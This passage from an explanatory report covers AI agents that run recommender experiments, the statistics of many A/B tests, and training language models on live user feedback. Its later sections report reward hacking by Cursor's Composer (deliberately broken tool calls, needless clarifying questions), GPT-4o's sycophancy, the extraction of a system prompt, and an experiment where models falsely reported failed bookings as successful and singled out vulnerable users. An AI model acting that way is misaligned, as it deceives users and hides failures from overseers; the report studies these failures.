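The standard test is a bandit problem, in which the model reads in its prompt which options it has tried and what reward each one gave, then chooses the next. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found that general-purpose language models usually needed a summary of past results or the help of an algorithm to explore reliably on such problems. *EVOLvE* (2024) reported that training on examples of optimal exploration let smaller models explore better than larger ones.

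Later studies found similar weaknesses. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on a poor option unless the prompt told them to explore. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) had a model carry out Thompson sampling in words. The model kept the counts correctly, but when it had to draw a plausible success rate for each option, its draws in many trials favoured the option with the most successes so far. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models lost to simple strategies on every task and with every budget. When the task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, the model whose behaviour the researchers examined often spent most of its budget around the first hill it found.

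The newest models still have trouble searching for hidden information, a skill related to experimentation. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on robot tasks that require this skill. The models failed most of the time, even though they could reliably perform the physical actions when they had the information. Between 43% and 46% of each model's failures began with evidence it had not found, and another 23% to 31% began with a wrong decision. Searching a room differs from planning A/B tests, so this is only indirect evidence about agents like YouTube's.

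Without explicit instructions, YouTube's agent drifted toward making tiny changes, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. Google had to tell it to "balance exploration, exploitation, and innovation".

Another remedy is to let the language model invent options and an algorithm choose among them. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models were good at narrowing a huge range of actions to a few candidates for an ordinary bandit algorithm. In *RecHarness*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to recommenders. Experts list directions for change, such as the architecture or the training settings. Thompson sampling picks the directions that have worked best or that remain uncertain, and the language model writes a specific change for each. If progress stalls, the algorithm can choose a larger structural change, which the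 system tunes for a few rounds before deciding whether to keep it.

Ling and colleagues compared ways of choosing the direction on four sets of Amazon reviews. They scored each way by how often the recommender's top ten included the item a customer reviewed next.

| Who chose the direction | Final score |
|---|---|
| Bandit algorithm | 0.637 |
| Nobody (the model could change anything) | 0.590 |
| Language model | 0.589 |
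| Random choice | 0.574 |

The language model's choices were only slightly better than random ones. This comparison used one type of recommender, and the scores came from the same validation data that guided the search, so the true gap could be smaller. The full system produced a change that Kuaishou tested for seven days on 10% of its advertising traffic. Revenue rose by 0.534% (0.34 to 0.73) and exposure by 0.559% (0.44 to 0.68). If exposure counts the ads shown, users saw more ads and the revenue from each stayed about the same. The live test didn't compare the bandit with other ways of choosing a direction.

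*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an independent benchmark for agents of this kind. An agent gets a working recommender, one graphics processor and 12 hours to improve the recommender, without internet access or the test answers. Seven combinations of a language model and agent software each attempted six tasks. They beat the original recommender in 35 of 42 cases, with an average gain of 16.1%. Gains averaged 29.2% on newer, less mature types of recommender but only 3.1% on predicting clicks, where the original was hard to improve.

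Tian and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' 4,425 experiments. Of these, 59% combined the predictions of several models and 26% adjusted numerical settings. Together with changes to the training procedure, these routine engineering experiments made up 91.7% of the total. The other 8.3% changed the features, architecture or objective. One agent scored 13.35% higher on average when given a library of ideas from published research and winning competition entries than when it brainstormed its own. That experiment used only one of the seven combinations, and almost all the benefit came from the newer types of recommender. It still suggests that the person who supplies the research idea at YouTube contributes something the agent could not easily replace.

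### A hundred tests a week

The benchmark doesn't involve live users. The evidence from live tests comes from Google and Kuaishou employees and their collaborators, who are reporting on their own systems and have an interest in good results. Outsiders can't rerun the tests. The number of tests is also a reason for caution.

Suppose a company tests 100 useless changes in a week, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. On average, five will show a significant effect, and half of those will look like improvements. The chance of at least one false improvement is 92%, compared with 12% for a team that tests five useless changes a week.

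The share of apparent improvements that are false depends on how good the agent's ideas are. If 10 of the 100 changes really help and the test detects 80% of those, the company finds about 8 real gains and 2.25 false ones, so 22% of its apparent successes are false. If only 2 of the 100 help, the figure is about 60%. So if an agent produces more experiments by testing worse ideas, each apparent success is less likely to be real.

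By the same reasoning, luck alone would produce up to about 2.5 significant gains in AgentX's 100 live tests, so perhaps a quarter of its ten launches were flukes. The guardrails and the minimum effect size should remove some of these flukes. But the option to extend a test adds false gains unless the significance threshold is adjusted for repeated looks at the data.

Some of YouTube's gains are too large to be luck. The new reward's local gain of 0.17% is more than seven standard errors from zero, which luck would not produce even in thousands of tests. But its site-wide gain of 0.05% is only about 3.3 standard errors from zero. If YouTube had tested 100 useless changes a week for six months, luck would have produced one or two gains that large. The true gains may also be smaller than measured, because a company that launches the best of many noisy results tends to pick those inflated by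 luck. This weakens the comparison with engineers' launches, since the agents had far more results to pick from.

A false gain can mislead the agents as well as the staff. Once it is recorded in YouTube's journal or Kuaishou's tree, it looks like evidence that an approach works, and the agent may run more tests on variations of that approach.

The simplest protection is to test each apparent success again on new users. Only 2.5% of the false gains would pass a second time, so the 2.5 a week would shrink to about one every 16 weeks. A real gain that each test detects 80% of the time would pass both tests 64% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries. To keep it at 10% among 100 tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.001 × k, and accepts the first k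 results. Ten discoveries would therefore require the tenth-smallest p-value to be 0.01 or less, which is much stricter than the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Changing a recommender or changing itself

The agents at YouTube and Kuaishou change a recommender, but the language models that propose the changes and interpret the results keep the same weights. If a change makes the recommender worse, the agent is still just as able to notice, and engineers can restore the old version. A language model that updated its own weights would also change the system that plans and judges the next experiment, so a bad update could make later bad updates harder to detect.

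For the same reason, a better recommender doesn't make the agent a better researcher. The agents improve mainly because their records grow. AgentX also rewrites its agents' instructions. One agent reads logs of past work and diagnoses what went wrong, and another edits the instructions of a single agent. The system then runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and keeps the new ones only if they score better and pass a safety check. In one case, five rounds of editing raised the score of the agent that generates ideas from 75% to 98%. Because a language model awards these scores, the increase shows that the agent's proposals fit the evaluator's criteria better, but its experiments may not have become more successful.

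Recommenders are also unusually easy to experiment on. YouTube's takes only hours to train, and the site has enough traffic to detect changes of a few hundredths of a per cent. A chatbot's weights take far more work to update, and its users' reactions are harder to interpret. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be an agent that, without changing the weights, tests changes to the surrounding product, such as length limits or the router that chooses which model answers.

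## Updating the model from live use

Cursor changes a language model's weights several times a day in response to its users. Its autocomplete model, Tab, is the easiest case to follow because each suggestion is short and the user accepts or ignores it within seconds.

### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer's next action is often impossible to predict, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing.

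A separate filter can decide whether to show a suggestion. Jain describes one that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab to stop producing bad suggestions in the first place, so it built its own threshold into the reward.

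In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises the reward therefore shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower the threshold to 10%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

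### The policy gradient

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a)]

θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) is the model's average reward with those weights. The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction of change in the weights that increases J fastest. The situation s is the state of the user's code, and the action a is either a particular suggestion or silence. The policy π(a|s, θ) gives the probability of that action, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes it more likely. R(s, a) is the reward. E is an average over the situations users bring and the actions the model takes in them.

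Each logged event changes the weights slightly, and a larger reward changes them more. Cursor can calculate these changes from its log without knowing why users accepted what they did.

But the average must be over actions from the model that Cursor is updating. Suppose that Tab can show either a short suggestion, which users accept 50% of the time, or a long one, which they accept 65% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.25 and 0.40, so training should favour the long one. The current version shows each half the time, and a single weight controls the choice, with a higher value favouring the short suggestion. In the standard set-up, ∇ log π is then +0.5 for the short suggestion and −0.5 for the long one. With fresh data the average push is

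0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 = −0.0375,

and the short suggestion becomes less likely, as it should. Now suppose the data come from an older version that showed the short suggestion 80% of the time. The average push is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.40 = +0.06.

The update now makes the worse suggestion more likely, only because the older version showed it more often.

Reweighting by the old probabilities would fix this example, but it fails for long replies. Cursor mostly avoids the problem by releasing a new checkpoint about every two hours.

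The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accept about as many suggestions as before and reject fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, rejections fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have made. However, Jain gives no baseline or confidence interval and doesn't explain how Cursor made the comparison.

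RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source team's attempt to reproduce the method. In ordinary training, a popular method called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer relative to the others, so that the model isn't penalized for hard questions. In live use, a programmer sees only one suggestion at each moment, so there are no others to compare it with. The team instead used a simpler method with noisier updates, and limited how much each update could change the model.

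It also had too few users, so another language model rated the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average rating of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's suggestions rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a related model about twenty times its size. Because the model that gave the ratings also scored the final test, some of that rise may reflect its biases.

### Composer and its five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor trains it largely in simulated coding environments. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that learning from real users avoids the errors that come from simulating them.

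Each five-hour cycle of the live training starts with billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint. Cursor turns their reactions into rewards, calculates an update to all the weights, and runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If nothing has got significantly worse, Cursor releases the new checkpoint.

The cycle needs so much data because users' reactions are noisy. Someone may complain because Composer made a mistake, or because their project is a mess. Averaging over n independent events shrinks the random part of an update by a factor of √n. Suppose the useful part of an update is one twentieth the size of the random variation in a single event. With 400 events, the useful and random parts are the same size. With 40,000, the useful part is ten times larger than the random part. A product with a few thousand users could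 still need weeks to collect enough data for one good update, even if it copied Cursor's software.

Jackson and colleagues report that an update to Composer 1.5 made more edits persist and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% in an A/B test, but they don't give confidence intervals, group sizes or the length of the test. If 10% of users' messages were dissatisfied follow-ups, the sample-size rule would require about 147,000 independent observations per group to detect that fall reliably. Cursor probably has that much traffic, so the effects may well be real, but nobody outside the company can check.

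Cursor's product page for Composer still describes live training with several new checkpoints a day, but gives no new A/B results. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports benchmark scores, which don't separate the effect of live training from that of other changes. Cursor's priorities may be shifting. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, announced in April that it planned to buy Cursor. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now shows Grok 4.7 in several demonstrations. It is unclear how much of Cursor's traffic still goes to Composer.

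### Learning from edits

A user who corrects a draft provides more information than one who accepts or rejects it, but has to do more work.

In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume that the user's corrected text is usually better than the model's draft, but not that it is ideal. If a user changes two lines of a recipe and leaves a clumsy third, the model should learn to prefer the new version to the old one without learning to copy the clumsy line.

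How fast a model can learn this way depends on how much the edits improve the drafts. Tucker and colleagues measure this by α, the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. If a draft recipe is worth 60 points to the user and the best possible recipe is worth 100, an edit that raises the draft to 70 has an α of 0.25. They prove that the average gap between the model's drafts and the best possible replies is at most L/α, where L measures how badly the model ranks drafts against their edits, plus a term for edits that fall short of α. Halving α therefore doubles the L/α term, but the model can still learn from the edits.

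The training itself uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a request x, a draft y and an edited text y⁺, it minimises

−log σ(β[log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]).

Here π₀ is the model before training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to π₀. The loss falls when the edited text gains probability relative to the draft, so training doesn't require a separate reward model.

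The edits in the experiments came from another language model, because real ones would have cost too much. The trained model improved even when the editing model rewrote only the last five tokens of a draft. In the main comparison, the editing model returned a reply only somewhat better than the draft, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's 67% of the time. The figure was only 56% when the model was trained on choices between two of its own drafts. The result barely changed when more than a third of the late edits made the draft worse. Many of those mistakes were probably small, since they arose when the drafts were already hard to improve.

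This is encouraging, but the models are old and the simulated editor had one consistent taste.

### Learning from the next message

More recent work trains on users' follow-up messages, so users don't have to fix anything. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It found that 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback, and only 1.25% gave praise.

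They used these messages in two ways. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the criticised reply in light of the user's complaint and was then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite. In the second, which also covered requests that drew no complaint, the model wrote 64 replies to the same request. A reward model picked the best and worst using a "persona", a short summary of the user's tastes based on their past conversations.

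The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, judging as the user might, preferred the new reply to ChatGPT's original one. In the last column, the model that wrote the new reply also had the persona in its input.

| Training | Conversation only | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 52.0% | 54.9% |
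| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting without any feedback, which added 13.8 points. Including the complaint added another 5.7. In a study, ten people preferred the two feedback-trained models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

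The complaint might have helped more if it had been about the reply it was paired with. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the log with Llama's, so users had written their complaints about different text. They also relied heavily on a filter that, among other things, removed any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. The rewrites improved the score by 23.4 points with the filter, but only 2.5 without it. Like the filters against trolls, it may also discard feedback from users with unusual tastes.

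Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed log. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that can train while people use it. It works with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer, and gets two signals from whatever follows each action, whether a user's message or the result of a command:

1. A judge model votes several times on whether the action went well, and the majority decides the reward: +1, −1 or 0.
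2. If the message contains a correction, the judge turns it into a short hint, such as "check the file first". The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates which words the model would then have favoured. Training moves the model towards those words even when the hint is absent.

The reward is a single number, available after almost every action. The hint contains far more information, but many messages don't include one. The earlier method of training on WildChat follow-ups is much like training on hints, except that it uses the user's whole message as the hint.

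Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted grading of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply met a user's preference three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that store notes without changing the model's weights.

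| Method | All three users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly helped. But updating the weights worked better than memory only when the three users shared a model, perhaps because three people supply data faster than one. The users also asked for different things in different tasks, so their preferences never conflicted. If two students wanted opposite styles for the same homework, shared weights could satisfy both only if the model could identify which student was asking.

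### Learning from a business outcome

Advertisers on Facebook can have a language model write variations of their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained for this tool with a reward based on whether people clicked on ads. This signal requires no effort from the advertisers.

Meta used old campaigns in which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture, title and audience. Comparing unrelated ads would be misleading, since a popular shoe gets more clicks than an insurance policy whatever the text. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as better. Meta trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to write text that the reward model scored highly.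 A length penalty stopped the ads from growing too long.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a version trained only to imitate good ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, p = 0.0296). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8).

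The extra variations complicate the result because Facebook favours whichever one performs best. An advertiser with more of them might therefore get more clicks even if each text were no better. The source of the gain may not matter to a business, but it matters for judging how well training on click rates improves a model's writing.

Clicks also stand in for purchases, which Meta considered too rare to train on. The training was a single round on old data. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating it with the results of AdLlama's own ads, which would be closer to what Cursor does.

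### Adapting to one user

All these methods can change the shared weights, so one person's taste can affect everyone's replies. A stored memory avoids that, and the user can correct it directly. But its notes take up part of the model's input every time, and the model has to use them well.

In Jin and colleagues' results, giving the persona to the untrained model slightly lowered its overall score. After the model was trained with complaints and personas, providing a persona raised the overall score by 2.9 points, but the score for following the user's immediate request fell from 45.5% to 44.5%. Notes about a person's preferences can evidently interfere with a specific request, such as when someone who likes statistics asks for a poem. Memory and weight updates therefore work better together, because updating the shared weights teaches the model how to use the notes, which contain what is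 particular to each person.

A company can also give each user a small set of extra weights, usually through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The company stores one copy of the main model and loads the right extra weights for each user. Deleting a user's extra weights restores the shared model exactly, but nobody can read those weights and correct a single mistake, as they could with a note.

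Tucker and colleagues trained additions of this size, but only to save computer memory, and did not test personalisation. Personalising a model is difficult because each user provides little data. One person might make ten useful edits a week, while the updates to Composer take billions of tokens. In Wang and colleagues' test, training separately for each of three users took about 50% more sessions than training for them together, and each user's preferences were simple enough to write in one line.

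Updating a model for each group may work better than updating it for each user. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A company's programmers share conventions and together produce far more data than any one of them, but a newcomer with different habits would still get the version suited to the majority.

### Forgetting old skills

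Training on live use can damage skills that users rarely call on, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The weights that help the cooking assistant write about dinner in English also help it write in Welsh. If a month's log is almost entirely in English, an update can improve the assistant's English but harm its Welsh, and the rewards will barely reflect the loss.

One protection is to keep the new model close to an old one. AdLlama's training penalized KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. RLinf used no such penalty and instead made each update very small to prevent forgetting, but it didn't report a test of other skills. Training normally calculates the KL penalty on the requests in the current data, so it protects answers to English requests for dinner recipes much better than answers to Welsh ones. If the company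 compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, tiny changes can also accumulate over the roughly 1,750 releases a year that a five-hour cycle allows.

Mixing old data into the updates is a more direct remedy. Suppose every fifth example comes from a fixed collection that covers Welsh, allergies, unit conversions and whatever else the assistant should still be able to do. An update that harmed the assistant's Welsh would increase its error on those examples, so training would counteract the harm. In 2022, OpenAI did something similar with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by mixing in updates on text from the model's original training. The model's scores on standard tests then fell less.

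The old data can be a collection of good replies to imitate, or old questions with new answers from the current model, if a program or another model can score those answers. Old logs of users' reactions are unsuitable. They come from older versions of the model, so they would bring back the bias in the example of the short and long suggestions.

It is unclear how much deployed models forget. In the study that trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations, the model became slightly worse at hard maths and coding. Wang and colleagues saw a more serious failure in an experiment with tools. When the training gave too little weight to correct final answers, replies grew until half of them hit the length limit. Capping the effect of each hint reduced the share to a fifth.

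Training on feedback can also improve other skills. Jin and colleagues trained Llama on maths conversations in which simulated users pointed out faulty steps, and its accuracy on GPQA, a test of advanced science, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%. But this was one round of training on clean feedback, which may harm old skills less than hundreds of rounds on live user behaviour. Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer don't compare training with and without old data, so the value of mixing it in remains uncertain for the products that update fastest.

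### When the task takes hours

Feedback becomes scarcer and less useful for training as tasks get longer. A Tab user reacts every few seconds, while someone who gives an agent a day's work may come back every few hours. A single judgment then has to cover everything the agent did.

The policy gradient applies a single reward to every token the model generated. This is harmless for a suggestion of ten tokens, but Cursor notes that one of Composer's tasks can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the task succeeds, training rewards the mistakes along with the good decisions. The updates favor good decisions over mistakes only when averaged over many tasks, because mistakes occur slightly more often in tasks that fail.

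Suppose a bad habit lowers an agent's chance of succeeding at a task from 70% to 65%. By the sample-size rule, detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,340 tasks with the habit and as many without it. If each task takes four hours, that is over 10,000 hours of work. But a programmer watching the agent might object to the habit the first time it appears.

If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on. One such error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward, so for Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the step where the mistake happens. The training process goes back to that step, inserts a reminder of the available tools, and calculates how the reminder changes the model's choice. It then adjusts the weights towards the changed choice, for that step only. The hints in OpenClaw-RL use the same idea. However, somebody has to know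 which step was wrong and what would have been better, which is easy for a missing tool and much harder for a poor design decision that causes trouble hours later.

A judge model can also score every step. Wang and colleagues added these scores to the reward for the final result. Accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on maths problems where the model used tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks that involved operating a computer's screen. They measured the second gain on the training tasks, so it is little evidence of improvement on new ones.

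Scoring individual steps doesn't always help. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents to interact with simulated users in eight environments, and scoring whole conversations worked better than giving each turn its own credit, possibly because the value of a turn, such as a clarifying question, often depends on what comes later. Wang and colleagues kept the final result in the reward, which limits the damage from a bad score for one step.

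Cursor treats the problem as unsolved. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists better use of longer-term training signals among the company's aims for future versions. Cursor keeps its training data fresh by updating the model often, but long tasks make this harder. If an agent spends eight hours on a task and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, the user will be judging a model that Cursor has already replaced.

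## How models learn to please users or cheat the reward

A release every five hours also gives a model many chances to find gaps in its reward. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer got a higher reward by avoiding work.

### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Composer sometimes writes a tool call that the software can't carry out. Cursor originally dropped these examples from the training data. Composer then learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because dropped examples brought no negative reward.

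As an invented example, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. Training neither rewards nor penalizes the broken call, but the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, so the broken call becomes more likely as honest attempts become less likely. On an easy task with an 80% chance of success, an honest attempt earns +0.6 on average, so the model keeps trying. The model therefore learns to make broken calls only on tasks it usually fails, which makes the trick easy to mistake for ordinary failure.

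Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of zero for making no suggestion. Composer's broken tool calls also received zero, but because of an oversight in how Cursor cleaned its data. Cursor now counts these calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed the problem.

The other gap concerned clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and users can't object to code it hasn't written. Composer learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants some of these questions, since requests can be ambiguous, but the reward should eventually stop favouring more of them. Because of a quirk in the reward function, which the post doesn't describe, it never did. Without intervention, the model would have made far fewer edits. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function to stabilise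 the editing rate.

### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. In live training, real users are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

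This is plausible for faults that users can see. A programmer will notice that a task isn't finished, or that the agent has asked a fourth question instead of writing any code. But Cursor's example supports the argument only partly. Composer was asking real users those needless questions and was still being rewarded for it. The company found the problem because it was also tracking how often Composer edited code.

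Training on user feedback can reward faults that users can't see. A programmer who asks for a login page will complain within a minute if the page doesn't load. But if it loads and stores passwords insecurely, they will probably keep the code, and the training system will count that as a success. A simulated environment could catch the fault by running a security test on every attempt.

Jackson and colleagues add that raising the reward leads to a better model if the reward captures what users want. When a model flatters users, they see exactly what it is doing and may reward it anyway.

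### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The faulty GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem of 2 May 2025 that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's results on fixed datasets were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that encouraged a well-meaning person's bad idea could pass. Flattery can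 also raise every measure in the A/B test, so the expert testers' unease was the only sign of a problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and the rollback began the following Monday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

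That exchange comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful, which OpenAI then tried on some of its users. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

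If so, users' approval could have shaped the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose HH over the other candidates. Choosing a candidate for its popularity can favour flattery even if training uses no thumbs data. If users like flattering replies and the candidates differ in how much they flatter, the most popular candidate will tend to be one of the more flattering.

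The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be partly true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

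The cause is also less certain than many retellings suggest. In its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller post-mortem, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". It added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that staff traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

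A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator pointed to another possible cause, the system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), he said he had extracted it from the faulty version and that it told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". Such an instruction could increase flattery without any change to the weights. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt before the rollback to limit the harm, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused the problem, since a new prompt can also restrain a badly trained model. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the results. Neither of its accounts describes such a test.

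The rollback didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though its reporting can't establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused.

In August 2025, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT‑5 the default, and some users complained that it was cold. Protests by loyal users had already saved GPT‑4o once when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that these users protested again, although the company said only 0.1% of its users still chose it every day.

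### How several small changes can reverse a ranking

OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but an invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the training system scores two replies to somebody's business plan. The honest reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one gets 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are

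honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*.

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.4. The honest reply scores 0.71 against 0.66 when *w* is 0.3, and 0.65 against 0.70 when *w* is 0.5.

Suppose the quality signal has a weight of 70 and the approval signal 30. One team adds a signal with a weight of 10 that also favours agreeable replies. The share of the weight that rewards agreeableness rises to 40 out of 110, or 36%, and the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one. Another team independently tests a different signal with the same weight and side effect, and gets the same result. When the company combines the two changes, the share that rewards agreeableness rises to 50 out of 120, or 42%, and the flattering reply scores higher. The quality signal still has a weight of 70, but its share has fallen from 70% to 58%.

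### Models that single out vulnerable users

Training on approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. The best-known experiment is Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They cite Chai Research, a chatbot company whose researchers reported in 2023 on training with real users' engagement, as a sign that developers already trained models this way. Chai's experiments show that some developers were pursuing engagement well before OpenAI added its thumbs signal.

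Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, and the training then favoured replies like those with especially good ratings and discouraged replies like those with especially bad ones. Another language model played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

- People tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, sought support from a therapy chatbot.
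- People asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error.
- People wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time and rated later replies after making their choice.
- People asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged people's worst impulses, and the political one agreed with extreme views. The booking case is the clearest counterexample to Cursor's argument, because users couldn't see the tool calls. The model learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded, since this earned better ratings than admitting failure.

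At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harm, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and behaved badly only with them, even when the descriptions didn't reveal that they were gullible.

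This kind of behaviour is hard to see in averages. If a model harms 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. User ratings don't reveal the harm either, because the harmed users give good ratings. The model from the 2% experiment scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

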